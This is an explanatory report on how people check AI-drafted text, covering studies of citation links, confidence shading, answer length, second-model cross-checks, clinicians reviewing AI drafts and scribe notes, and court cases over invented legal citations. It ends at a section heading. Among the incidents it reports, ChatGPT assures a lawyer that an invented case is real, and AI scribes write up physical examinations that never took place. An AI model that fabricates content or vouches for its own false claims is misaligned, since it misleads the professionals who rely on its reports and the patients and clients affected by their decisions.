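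The paper suggests that people used the diagram to check the answer instead of consulting outside sources. But the figures in the diagram were the AI's own estimates, so reading them doesn't verify the answer. The estimates may also have been poor, since language models are often overconfident and the researchers chose not to select answers for the quality of their uncertainty figures.

Less checking didn't lead to more mistakes, possibly because the questions were so hard that checking didn't help much. One participant who reported carefully verifying answers through web searches still got only half of them right. The doctor, however, could settle the stenosis claim with one look at the scan report, so she would lose an effective check if a diagram persuaded her not to look.

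Other experiments have had better results with similar marks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a lab study in which highlighting the AI's confidence helped people catch errors. They also cite work in which showing word-level uncertainty reduced overreliance, though such designs often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them decide when to rely on the AI. The effect of shading words probably depends heavily on the task and on how well the shading matches real errors.

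### Visual tools for checking summaries

When a summary draws on dozens of documents, people have to find the right source before they can check a claim. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a tool that splits each sentence into claims and has a language model label each one as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The tool colours the sentence in proportion to those labels. In their example, a summary sentence describes Hurricane Harvey as intensifying quickly over warm water and hitting Texas as a Category 5 storm. The sentence appears part green (supported) and part red (contradicted). Selecting the red claim highlights a source passage that puts the storm in Category 4.

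Eighteen people used three versions of the tool to answer ten questions about a summary of 60 news articles, with a different set of articles each time. Only the layout of the articles changed between versions, while the coloured labels stayed the same. People scored an average of 6.3 out of 10 with a plain list. They scored 8.6 with a map that placed articles near the related part of the summary, and the same with a map that grouped similar articles. They were fastest with the map based on the summary, taking 8.2 minutes compared with 12.3 with the list.

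This is a large gain, but it is evidence about layout rather than marks. Seven of the ten questions asked which topics the articles covered or which articles were most relevant, and the clearest improvements were on questions like these. A map could still help people notice omissions. In one demonstration, it showed that a summary barely covered a cluster of 26 science articles, which someone reading the summary and opening its sources one by one might never have noticed.

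The experiment doesn't test whether people would notice a wrong label. Everyone had the labels, and one task asked people to find the documents that had contributed to a sentence's label. That task rewards understanding how the software chose a label, but a doctor also needs to notice when a label is wrong.

Software could also mark contradictions within an answer. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. With only three such questions, something else about them may explain the gap. But if the contradictions do explain it, most people still missed or ignored them,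 and highlighting them might help.

### Does a green mark replace checking?

The biggest risk with marks is that people will take a green mark to mean somebody has already checked the claim. In the doctor's draft, the claim of severe stenosis would probably be marked green, because the mistyped progress note supports it, and the invented rheumatology appointment would probably be marked red. She would then look into the appointment and have less reason than before to open the scan report.

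One could reply that a mark is meant to steer people away from some claims, since the doctor can't check all 20. The coloured quotes did direct attention this way. Among the 18 people who hovered over both badges and underlines, low-confidence quotes averaged 3.2 hovers each and high-confidence quotes 0.9.

The results for the diagram that reduced checking in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also give this reply some support. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The group without an uncertainty display searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between the AI's right and wrong answers. So the diagram seems to have mainly reduced searches where there was no error to find, as a good mark should, but it didn't make people's final answers more accurate.

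Whether marks help also depends on how much a person would check without them. Suppose that marks lead a doctor to open the evidence for 80% of the red claims and 5% of the green ones. If the software marks a share r of the errors in red, the chance that she opens the evidence for any given error is

0.8r + 0.05(1 − r)

Marks help a doctor who would otherwise open 20% of sources if the software flags more than 20% of errors, but they help a careful doctor who would otherwise open 60% only if it flags more than 73%. The language model that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested rejected 64% of unsupported numbers. If the software flagged errors at that rate, the first doctor's chance of opening the evidence for an error would rise from 20% to 53%, while the careful doctor's would fall from 60% to 53%.

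The numbers for the doctors are invented, and a careful doctor might well ignore the green marks and keep checking as before. But the example shows why a hospital should find out how much its doctors already check before it adds marks. The average result could improve even if the doctors who had been catching the most errors began to catch fewer.

Better labels might reduce that loss. With "Matches progress note" instead of a green tick, the doctor can see that the support comes from a colleague's note and not from the scan. A designer could also mark only the doubtful claims, so that nothing on the screen looks like approval. The experiments above didn't compare red marks alone with red and green marks together, although that would be a simple way to test whether the green marks do harm.

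## Experiments with shorter answers and second sources

Links and marks help people find the evidence for a claim, while a short default output reduces the number of claims they have to check. If the doctor sees six claims instead of 20 and spends ten seconds on each source, she can open them all in about a minute and keep most of the three minutes that the Stanford drafts saved at best. She also sees less of the fluent detail that can make a wrong answer sound well informed.

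The drawback is that she doesn't see the other 14 claims. If the draft's two errors are equally likely to be anywhere in it, an average of 0.6 of them will be among the six claims she sees, and 48% of the time neither will be. If her signature covers the full draft, she signs an average of 1.4 errors she has never seen. If the six lines are the whole document, those errors are removed, but so are an average of 12.6 correct claims that the next doctor might need.

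When an interface shows a short answer by default and hides the rest, the software therefore determines which claims readers spot-check. This works well only if the visible lines contain the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

### Longer explanations and confidence

The best evidence for short answers is that people trust long ones more, without being any better at judging whether they are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people AI answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

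Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than the bare phrase. People would rate a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the bare phrase, compared with 50% for guessing. The data were about four times as likely if these two rates did not really differ as if they did.

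The models produced their answers before the explanations, so longer explanations couldn't have come with better answers, and the experiment could isolate how length affects readers. But it didn't test products that ask the model for a brief answer from the start, and a model that writes less might also make different mistakes. The experiment also measured participants' confidence rather than whether they checked the answers, and most knew too little about the subjects to find errors unaided.

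A short answer can still include a warning, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Phrases like this lowered people's confidence whatever the length of the explanation. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence (the probability it gave its own answer), people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They didn't choose better answers themselves, though, presumably because they knew that an answer was doubtful but not which one was right, whereas the doctor could find out from the scan report.

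### Length and error detection

An experiment that measured whether people noticed errors had less encouraging results for short answers. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers written by GPT-5, a model from 2025. Seven of the answers contained planted errors. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct. The table gives the rates estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

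| Length of the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers recognised | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | −4 points |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 35 points |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 10 points |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to think about but not so much that people feel overwhelmed. They also recommend limiting the length of answers unless the user asks for more detail. Their own figures give little support for that recommendation, since people missed the most errors in the short answers.

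But these figures are weak evidence about the effect of length. The researchers used whatever lengths the model produced, so each length group contained different problems. Each of the three groups had, on average, only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so one unusually obvious error could have produced the peak in the middle group. Adding participants wouldn't fix this, because the experiment would need to show different people the same error at different lengths. The problems were also logic exercises with no source to open, so the experiment measured only judgement.

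### What a short answer can leave out

The way Friedman and colleagues planted their errors is more informative than the differences in length. They changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so the wrong answers contradicted themselves. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". If the interface had hidden the reasoning behind a button, participants would have had to press it to see the switch.

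In the experiment with the fictional system Theta, Kim and colleagues similarly found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but explanations overall made people accept more wrong answers. Cutting the explanation would therefore remove some warnings and a lot of false reassurance. Which effect is larger depends on how often wrong answers have a visible flaw. Errors in a discharge summary often don't, since a mistaken claim of "severe" stenosis can read well whether the summary is short or long.

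De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, which give some of the AI's reasoning and leave the user to work out the rest, in two experiments with 264 and 210 people. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On this evidence, showing all the reasoning is the better choice for a designer worried about overreliance.

That conflicts with Kim and colleagues' result, possibly because an explanation is useful only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task oneself. Someone reading about the population of Brazil has to look up the figures or trust them. De Jong (2026) later pointed out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested designs that prompt reflection in single sessions. A doctor who at first finds it interesting to complete a partial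 explanation may find it a nuisance after a few days.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld conclusions

A short default usually gives the conclusion and hides the reasoning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did the reverse in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They had GPT-4o argue for an answer without stating it, so people had to follow the argument to find out what it recommended. They compared this with ordinary advice, advice with uncertain words highlighted in red, and advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify the information.

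Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again. For the logic questions, the table covers the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| Form of the advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
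|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the conclusion withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and withholding the conclusion both significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed correct advice less often, by 14 and 8 points. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with about 100 people per group and two questions each, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

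Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of the first column to the second, but it would be a mistake to build a product on this result.

 

The researchers tested that ratio 12 times, once for each of three designs on the logic questions and at three levels of strictness for each design on the bean jars. Only this result was significant (p = .04), and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio on the bean jars. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a study in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice.

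The disclaimer added little to the time people spent on the advice. Highlighting added more, and withholding the conclusion added the most. On the bean jars, where people had to do the last step of the sum themselves, withholding the conclusion nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Some seem to have decided that the sum wasn't worth the effort. If any move towards the AI's number counts as reliance, the share of people who relied on good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who relied on bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. The two drops are almost the same, which suggests people were ignoring the AI more rather than judging it better.

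None of the designs significantly changed how many questions people got right. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could only make them think again. A disclaimer might have more effect where people can check other sources, though they might ignore it there too.

### Four kinds of second source

People asked to compare a claim with a second source could consult an independent document, another person, another AI system or the same system again. These sources differ mainly in how likely they are to repeat any error in the claim.

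The strongest check is an independent document, such as the scan report. A later clinic letter that copied its history from the mistyped progress note is not independent.

Another person can know things that aren't in the record, such as a ward clerk who may remember that nobody rang rheumatology. A colleague who reads only the finished draft can help less, since the same smooth prose could mislead both the colleague and the doctor. But people notice different things, as the clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study did, so a second reader would flag some claims that the doctor had passed, though the two might then argue about who was right.

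A second AI system is cheap and fast, so the doctor could compare all 20 claims against its answers without asking anyone for help. How much this helps depends on whether the second system makes different mistakes from the first.

Asking the same system again is the weakest check. A changed answer is a useful warning, but a stable answer can be wrong every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it, with agreement across repeated attempts averaging about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Claude. In those cases, asking either model again would usually have produced the same wrong answer.

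### Searching alone or with an AI fact-checker

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared people's own searches with help from an AI fact-checker, also called Althea. The 961 US participants judged news claims in one of four conditions. In "Summary", the system gave a verdict with its sources. In "Exploratory", people chose what to look at, such as a source's record for accuracy, earlier fact-checks or the arguments on each side. In "Self-search", they checked the claim with their usual websites and tools. The control group read unrelated news. About ten days later, 601 participants returned and judged claims they hadn't seen before, without Althea.

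| Condition | Claims judged correctly straight after the task | New claims judged correctly ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both AI conditions beat searching alone by more than 10 points at the time of the decision, which is the result that matters for a verification control. But the study favoured the AI, because professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly all the claims and Althea could often look up the answer. No such ruling exists for the doctor's patient. The claims also came from news and rumours rather than an AI draft, so the study doesn't show whether a second AI system would catch the first one's mistakes.

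The two AI conditions may also have been more alike than their names suggest, which might explain why their scores were almost the same. The paper describes Exploratory in one place as giving no verdict and in another as giving one after the evidence.

Ten days later, the self-search group scored 16 points higher than the control group, which had read unrelated news, and the AI groups did no better than the control group. Churina and colleagues conclude that people learn to check claims by doing it unaided. This may be right, but 16 points is a large lead after one short session. The researchers recruited the self-search group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67 to 75% in the other groups. The people who returned may have been the keenest checkers. The researchers report that self-search stays ahead under a worst-case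 adjustment for this. But they didn't log what the group consulted, and people who had searched the web in the first session may have done so again in the second.

Searching online to evaluate a false story can also make people more likely to believe it, according to earlier research that Churina and colleagues cite. A second-source prompt that names a document, such as "compare with the scan report", avoids that risk better than a general one such as "check this elsewhere".

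### How often AI models make the same mistake

Different AI models share errors much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions with more options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

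Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for a hospital, which will presumably want two good models. Replacing one of them with a worse model would produce more disagreement, but much of it would come from the worse model's own mistakes.

The models in that comparison are now old, so current models may have more or fewer errors in common. Current models still differ widely in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models without web access, and their multiple-choice scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A second model from the bottom of that range would wrongly flag many correct answers.

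Some pairs of models also share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asked models the same science questions five times each and compared every attempt by one model with every attempt by another. Among the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, it counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. This rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs the paper uses as illustrations. A buyer could run the same test on a sample of old discharge summaries before choosing a second model.

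### What a second model can catch

Suppose the doctor's hospital has a second model answer the question behind each of the 20 claims, such as "How severe is the stenosis?", and flags any answer that differs from the draft. An error escapes if the second model makes the same one:

share of errors missed = chance that the second model is wrong when the first is × chance that their wrong answers match

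Each model is wrong about 10% of claims. If their errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, the second model would miss 0.10 × 0.33 = 3.3% of the first model's errors. But hard questions tend to be hard for both. If the second model were wrong on half of the claims the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, as in Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, it would miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the first model's errors.

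| Average for the 20-claim draft | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged (of 2) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Correct claims flagged (of 18) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The 50% is invented. It puts this pair at 20% on the measure that ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, so it isn't extreme.

The second model is useful even when the models share errors. The doctor would open about 2.4 flagged claims and, if she notices 80% of the errors in them, would catch 1.1 of the two errors on average. Five random checks would catch 0.4. But anyone who assumed that the models erred independently would think a claim on which they agreed was about eight times safer than it is (last row).

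The two errors also differ in a way the average doesn't show. A second model is unlikely to invent the same rheumatology appointment, so it would probably expose that error. But if it relies on the same mistyped progress note, it will also answer "severe", even if its developers trained it differently. The hospital could reduce this risk by giving the second model only the original test results, which would make it an easy way to consult an independent document.

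### When two answers conflict

A disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. When Churina and colleagues put ten of their claims to several AI tools, Perplexity called a viral hoax true, while ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Althea all correctly rejected it. Someone using only Perplexity would have had no hint of a problem, but comparing its answer with any of the others would have given them a good reason to look further.

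Seeing a conflicting answer may not make people look further. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, everyone counted in the table had already reached an answer that conflicted with the AI's. When the AI was wrong, people given ordinary advice still switched to its answer 56% of the time. They had no evidence to help them resolve the conflict.

An interface that shows the doctor "severe" from one model and "moderate" from another could leave her in the same position. She might pick the answer that sounds more confident, or the one already in the draft because keeping it takes no work. Adding a third model to break the tie would encourage her to go with the majority, which would be wrong if two models shared an error. The disagreement is more useful for triggering a gate that opens the scan report beside the two answers and requires her to settle the question from the report.

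## Professional sign-off in medicine and law

Most people in the experiments so far had no special training in the subject and little to lose by being wrong. Doctors and lawyers have both expertise and liability, but they often don't check AI output without an interface that makes them do it. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations, small trials and mistakes serious enough to reach a judge.

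### Doctors answering patients' messages

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 messages of the kind patients send through a hospital's website. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

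At least 65% of the physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed about two thirds of the errors and that only one of the 20 physicians fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

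These figures imply that at least 20% of the physicians edited a faulty draft without correcting the error, since at least 65% missed the error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched. A hospital that took edits as proof of checking would count those physicians as having checked the draft carefully, even though they missed the error.

But Biro and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't show that the drafts caused the mistakes. Physicians writing their own replies might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The study also can't show whether another interface would have helped. With only 20 people, an observed rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 57%. The physicians may also have been less careful than usual because no real patient could be harmed.

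An evidence gate would probably have helped with only some of these errors. A link to the patient's medication list would expose the misspelled drug. A link to the vaccine guidance would help only if it led to the current version. For the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, the physicians already had the evidence in the patient's message, but they needed to think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention.

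Physicians may also be warier in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. In the simulation, by contrast, physicians sent over a third of faulty drafts unedited. Clinicians who can ignore a draft probably use the ones that look best, whereas the simulation showed physicians a draft for every message. The pilots' editing rates are also poor evidence that clinicians found the errors.

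### How much editing a draft needs

Clinicians may send a draft unedited because fixing it can take as long as writing the reply themselves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing effort using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at Dartmouth Health, a rural American hospital system. They used about 144,000 to train models and drew their test messages from the rest.

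No clinician edited a draft in this study. A language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. The researchers then counted the content that matched (M), the content the clinician would have to add (A) and the content they would have to delete (D). The score was

edit-F1 = 2M ÷ (2M + A + D)

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues describe as a 25 to 26% reduction in edits. The formula compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and then writing the whole reply, which is an odd baseline because a clinician without a draft has nothing to delete.

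AI drafts look less useful when compared with writing from scratch. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, covered 43% of what clinicians wrote, and only 20% of its own text matched theirs. At those rates, a clinician who needs a ten-sentence reply would get a draft of about 21 sentences, keep four, delete 17 and write six more. The draft saves time only if reading a sentence and deciding to delete it takes less than about a quarter as long as writing one.

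Not all of this editing corrects mistakes. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored just 0.24, so clinicians would rewrite each other's replies about as much as those of the best models.

But some differences do matter for safety. The table gives the estimated share of replies that contained each kind of content, with averages for three small models that had no special training or instructions:

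| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models gave answers where clinicians often asked questions first. In one example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the drug might require some changes in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A link beside the dietary advice might have led to a good source without prompting anyone to ask about pregnancy.

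The Dartmouth work also appears to favour short drafts, but the evidence is anecdotal. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, while longer drafts can introduce incorrect information. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30% of the text. The researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes. Dartmouth's article describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital network doesn't let clinicians use the models on live messages.

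### What AI scribes get wrong

A doctor who has just seen a patient should be better at checking an AI draft than one answering a message, because she remembers the conversation. AI scribes, which turn a recording of a consultation into a clinical note, rely on that memory to catch errors.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. The researchers used one AI model to propose errors in the 565 notes, then told two models from different companies to reject every proposal they defensibly could. At least one confirmed error still remained in 31.3% of the notes. The errors clustered in allergies, medication and invented patient identities. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples of confirmed errors mixed with rejected proposals, and upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors.

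Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, although no examination had taken place. In one consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section that described the patient's rash.

Fox and colleagues tested unsigned notes, so they can't say how many of these errors a clinician would have caught. If clinicians caught only a third of them, as Biro's physicians did, at least a fifth of signed notes would still contain one. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for doctors who read the note before signing, since they would know that they hadn't examined a patient over the telephone.

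The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors that the review confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. If a hospital compares two scribes using the vendors' own figures, the difference may therefore reflect the vendors' standards more than their products. In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided flagged them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software's standard may have been too strict.

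### Do clinicians open the links?

Several medical tools now link each statement to its source. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, has one of the simplest designs. According to its help page *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a clinician highlights text in the note, the software marks the matching passage of the transcript, and a double-click plays the original audio. The audio matters because the transcript can be wrong too. These checks are optional, and the page gives no figures on how many clinicians use them.

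In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a similar design for summaries of long medical records. Clicking a sentence in the summary opens the original note at the sentence closest in meaning. Forty-six medical students and doctors tried it on records of invented patients and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Two of the three authors work for Abstractive Health, a company in this business.

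Participants could inspect as many sentences as they liked. The researchers recorded every session on video, but they reported neither a count of clicks nor a measure of errors caught. One participant said the links made it "much easier to trust the summary", but that trust is useful only if the summary is accurate. The software classed a sentence as verified when its similarity to the source passed a threshold. "Severe aortic stenosis" and "moderate aortic stenosis" are so similar that the software might well have classed the doctor's false claim as verified.

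The best trial of a tool that links its claims to sources comes from Duke University's health system, which built the tool. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 doctors, nurses and other staff to complete tasks such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Each person did five cases with Scout, which cites the record for every claim and shows the relevant passage, and five with the ordinary record system. The researchers asked them to verify their work when they used Scout.

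With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Senior physicians who didn't know which tool a participant had used scored accuracy 0.20 points higher with Scout on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than the record system. They scored completeness 0.84 points higher.

This suggests that people can save time with an AI summary without doing worse work. But every Scout user had the links, so the trial can't show that the links prevented errors. Perhaps Scout made few errors. Gao and colleagues' main text doesn't report how often people opened a citation. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, so they don't seem to have become overconfident.

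In five of Scout's outputs, an automated judge marked 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but people who compared them with the record found support for 11. Two of the other six were true but lacked a proper citation, which leaves four wrong claims, or about 2%. Some of the problems arose because Scout had relied on old information that a newer note contradicted. Anyone who opened a citation to the old note would have found a real document that agreed with the claim, and so could have missed the error.

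Doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, added links after a study of AI drafts that lacked them. In that study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident physicians edited AI drafts less than human-written ones. They had ten minutes to read the record and three to improve each text, and their instructions called for text free of invented content. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They judged the human-written version freer of invented content in 26% of comparisons and the AI version in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest.

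The residents made fewer edits to the AI drafts but also left more errors in them, mostly minor ones, so better drafts can't fully explain the fewer edits. The AI drafts may also have had more errors to begin with, in which case the residents may have been just as careful with them. The drafts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

Each fact in NYU Langone's drafts now links to a clinical note. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the hospital plans a randomised trial in which some clinicians get the tool and others don't. The trial could show whether the tool improves notes or saves time, but testing the links would require a third group that has the tool without links.

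Records from everyday use don't show whether physicians checked the drafts they used. In the Stanford pilot, physicians used the drafts, which had citations, in 57% of discharges, according to the trade publication TechTarget. That figure shows only that they were willing to turn a draft down.

Stanford also runs ChatEHR, a chatbot that answers questions about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report 23,000 sessions in its first three months and estimate an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. The estimate comes from an automated judge similar to Duke's. If this judge was wrong as often as Duke's was in that small sample, the true total would be about 0.8 errors per summary instead of 2.3. New users watch a training video that stresses the need to verify. The monitoring the paper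 describes covers response times, common tasks, error rates, users' ratings and costs, but not whether users verify ChatEHR's output.

### Invented cases and misused ones

Lawyers can check AI claims more easily than doctors in one respect, because they can look up whether a published case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents, several of which it invented. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the invented cases, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

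Both lawyers had the training to check the citations, and LoDuca was formally responsible for the brief. But he relied on Schwartz, and Schwartz relied on ChatGPT. A control that required them to open each case in a legal database before filing would have stopped them, because the cases ChatGPT had invented would not have been there.

Such filings continued despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were careless. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors.

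The database also over-represents errors that are easy to find. An opponent who searches for an invented case finds nothing and can tell the judge. If the case is real but doesn't support the argument, somebody has to read it to find the error, and the two sides may still disagree about what it means. Lawyers stretched precedents long before AI, so a judge may not suspect that AI was involved.

*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, shows how this second kind of error gets through. The lawyer wrote a draft and asked ChatGPT to improve it. He then used other AI systems to check the result for errors, and filed it without reading it again. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cited cases existed, but they didn't contain the quoted words. The court fined him $10,000.

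His only second source was other AI systems, and the false quotations survived. His opponents also missed them, which was part of the reason the court refused to award the opponents costs. A link to each case would usually have opened a genuine judgment, so someone still had to search the judgment for the quotation to catch the error. That search takes seconds, and software can do it. An accurate quotation can still mislead, for example if it comes from a dissenting judge, and only reading the judgment will reveal that.

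Even a real case that supports the point may no longer be good law because a higher court has overruled it. Lawyers have long used citators, databases that flag such cases. The outdated information in Scout's answers is the same problem in medicine, but doctors usually have no equivalent tool to warn them that a later note contradicts the one they have opened.

### What the rules ask for

US federal courts required lawyers to check their filings long before generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The judge in *Mata* relied on this rule.

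Some judges wanted a more specific certification. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began to require lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person would check its text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. This second-source requirement rules out checking with another chatbot. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar requirement but rejected it in 2024. The case against such certificates is that Rule 11 already covers the same conduct, and a lawyer who signs a filing without checking it may sign a certificate just as carelessly. But a lawyer who has never heard of invented precedents can learn about them from the certificate before filing.

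Under a 2016 US law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets several criteria. One is that the software must be designed to let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this test.

The criterion gives companies a reason to build good links to sources, but it concerns what clinicians can do, so software could meet it even if nobody ever opened a source. Because it applies to recommendations, it may not cover a tool that only drafts a discharge summary.

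Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

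These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Software that only drafts clinical notes may fall into neither group. The high-risk list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a private lawyer write a brief.

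Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to check a system's output in only one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. For other systems, the article requires that people be able to oversee them, but it doesn't specify how to verify that they did.

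### Does a logged check only move the blame?

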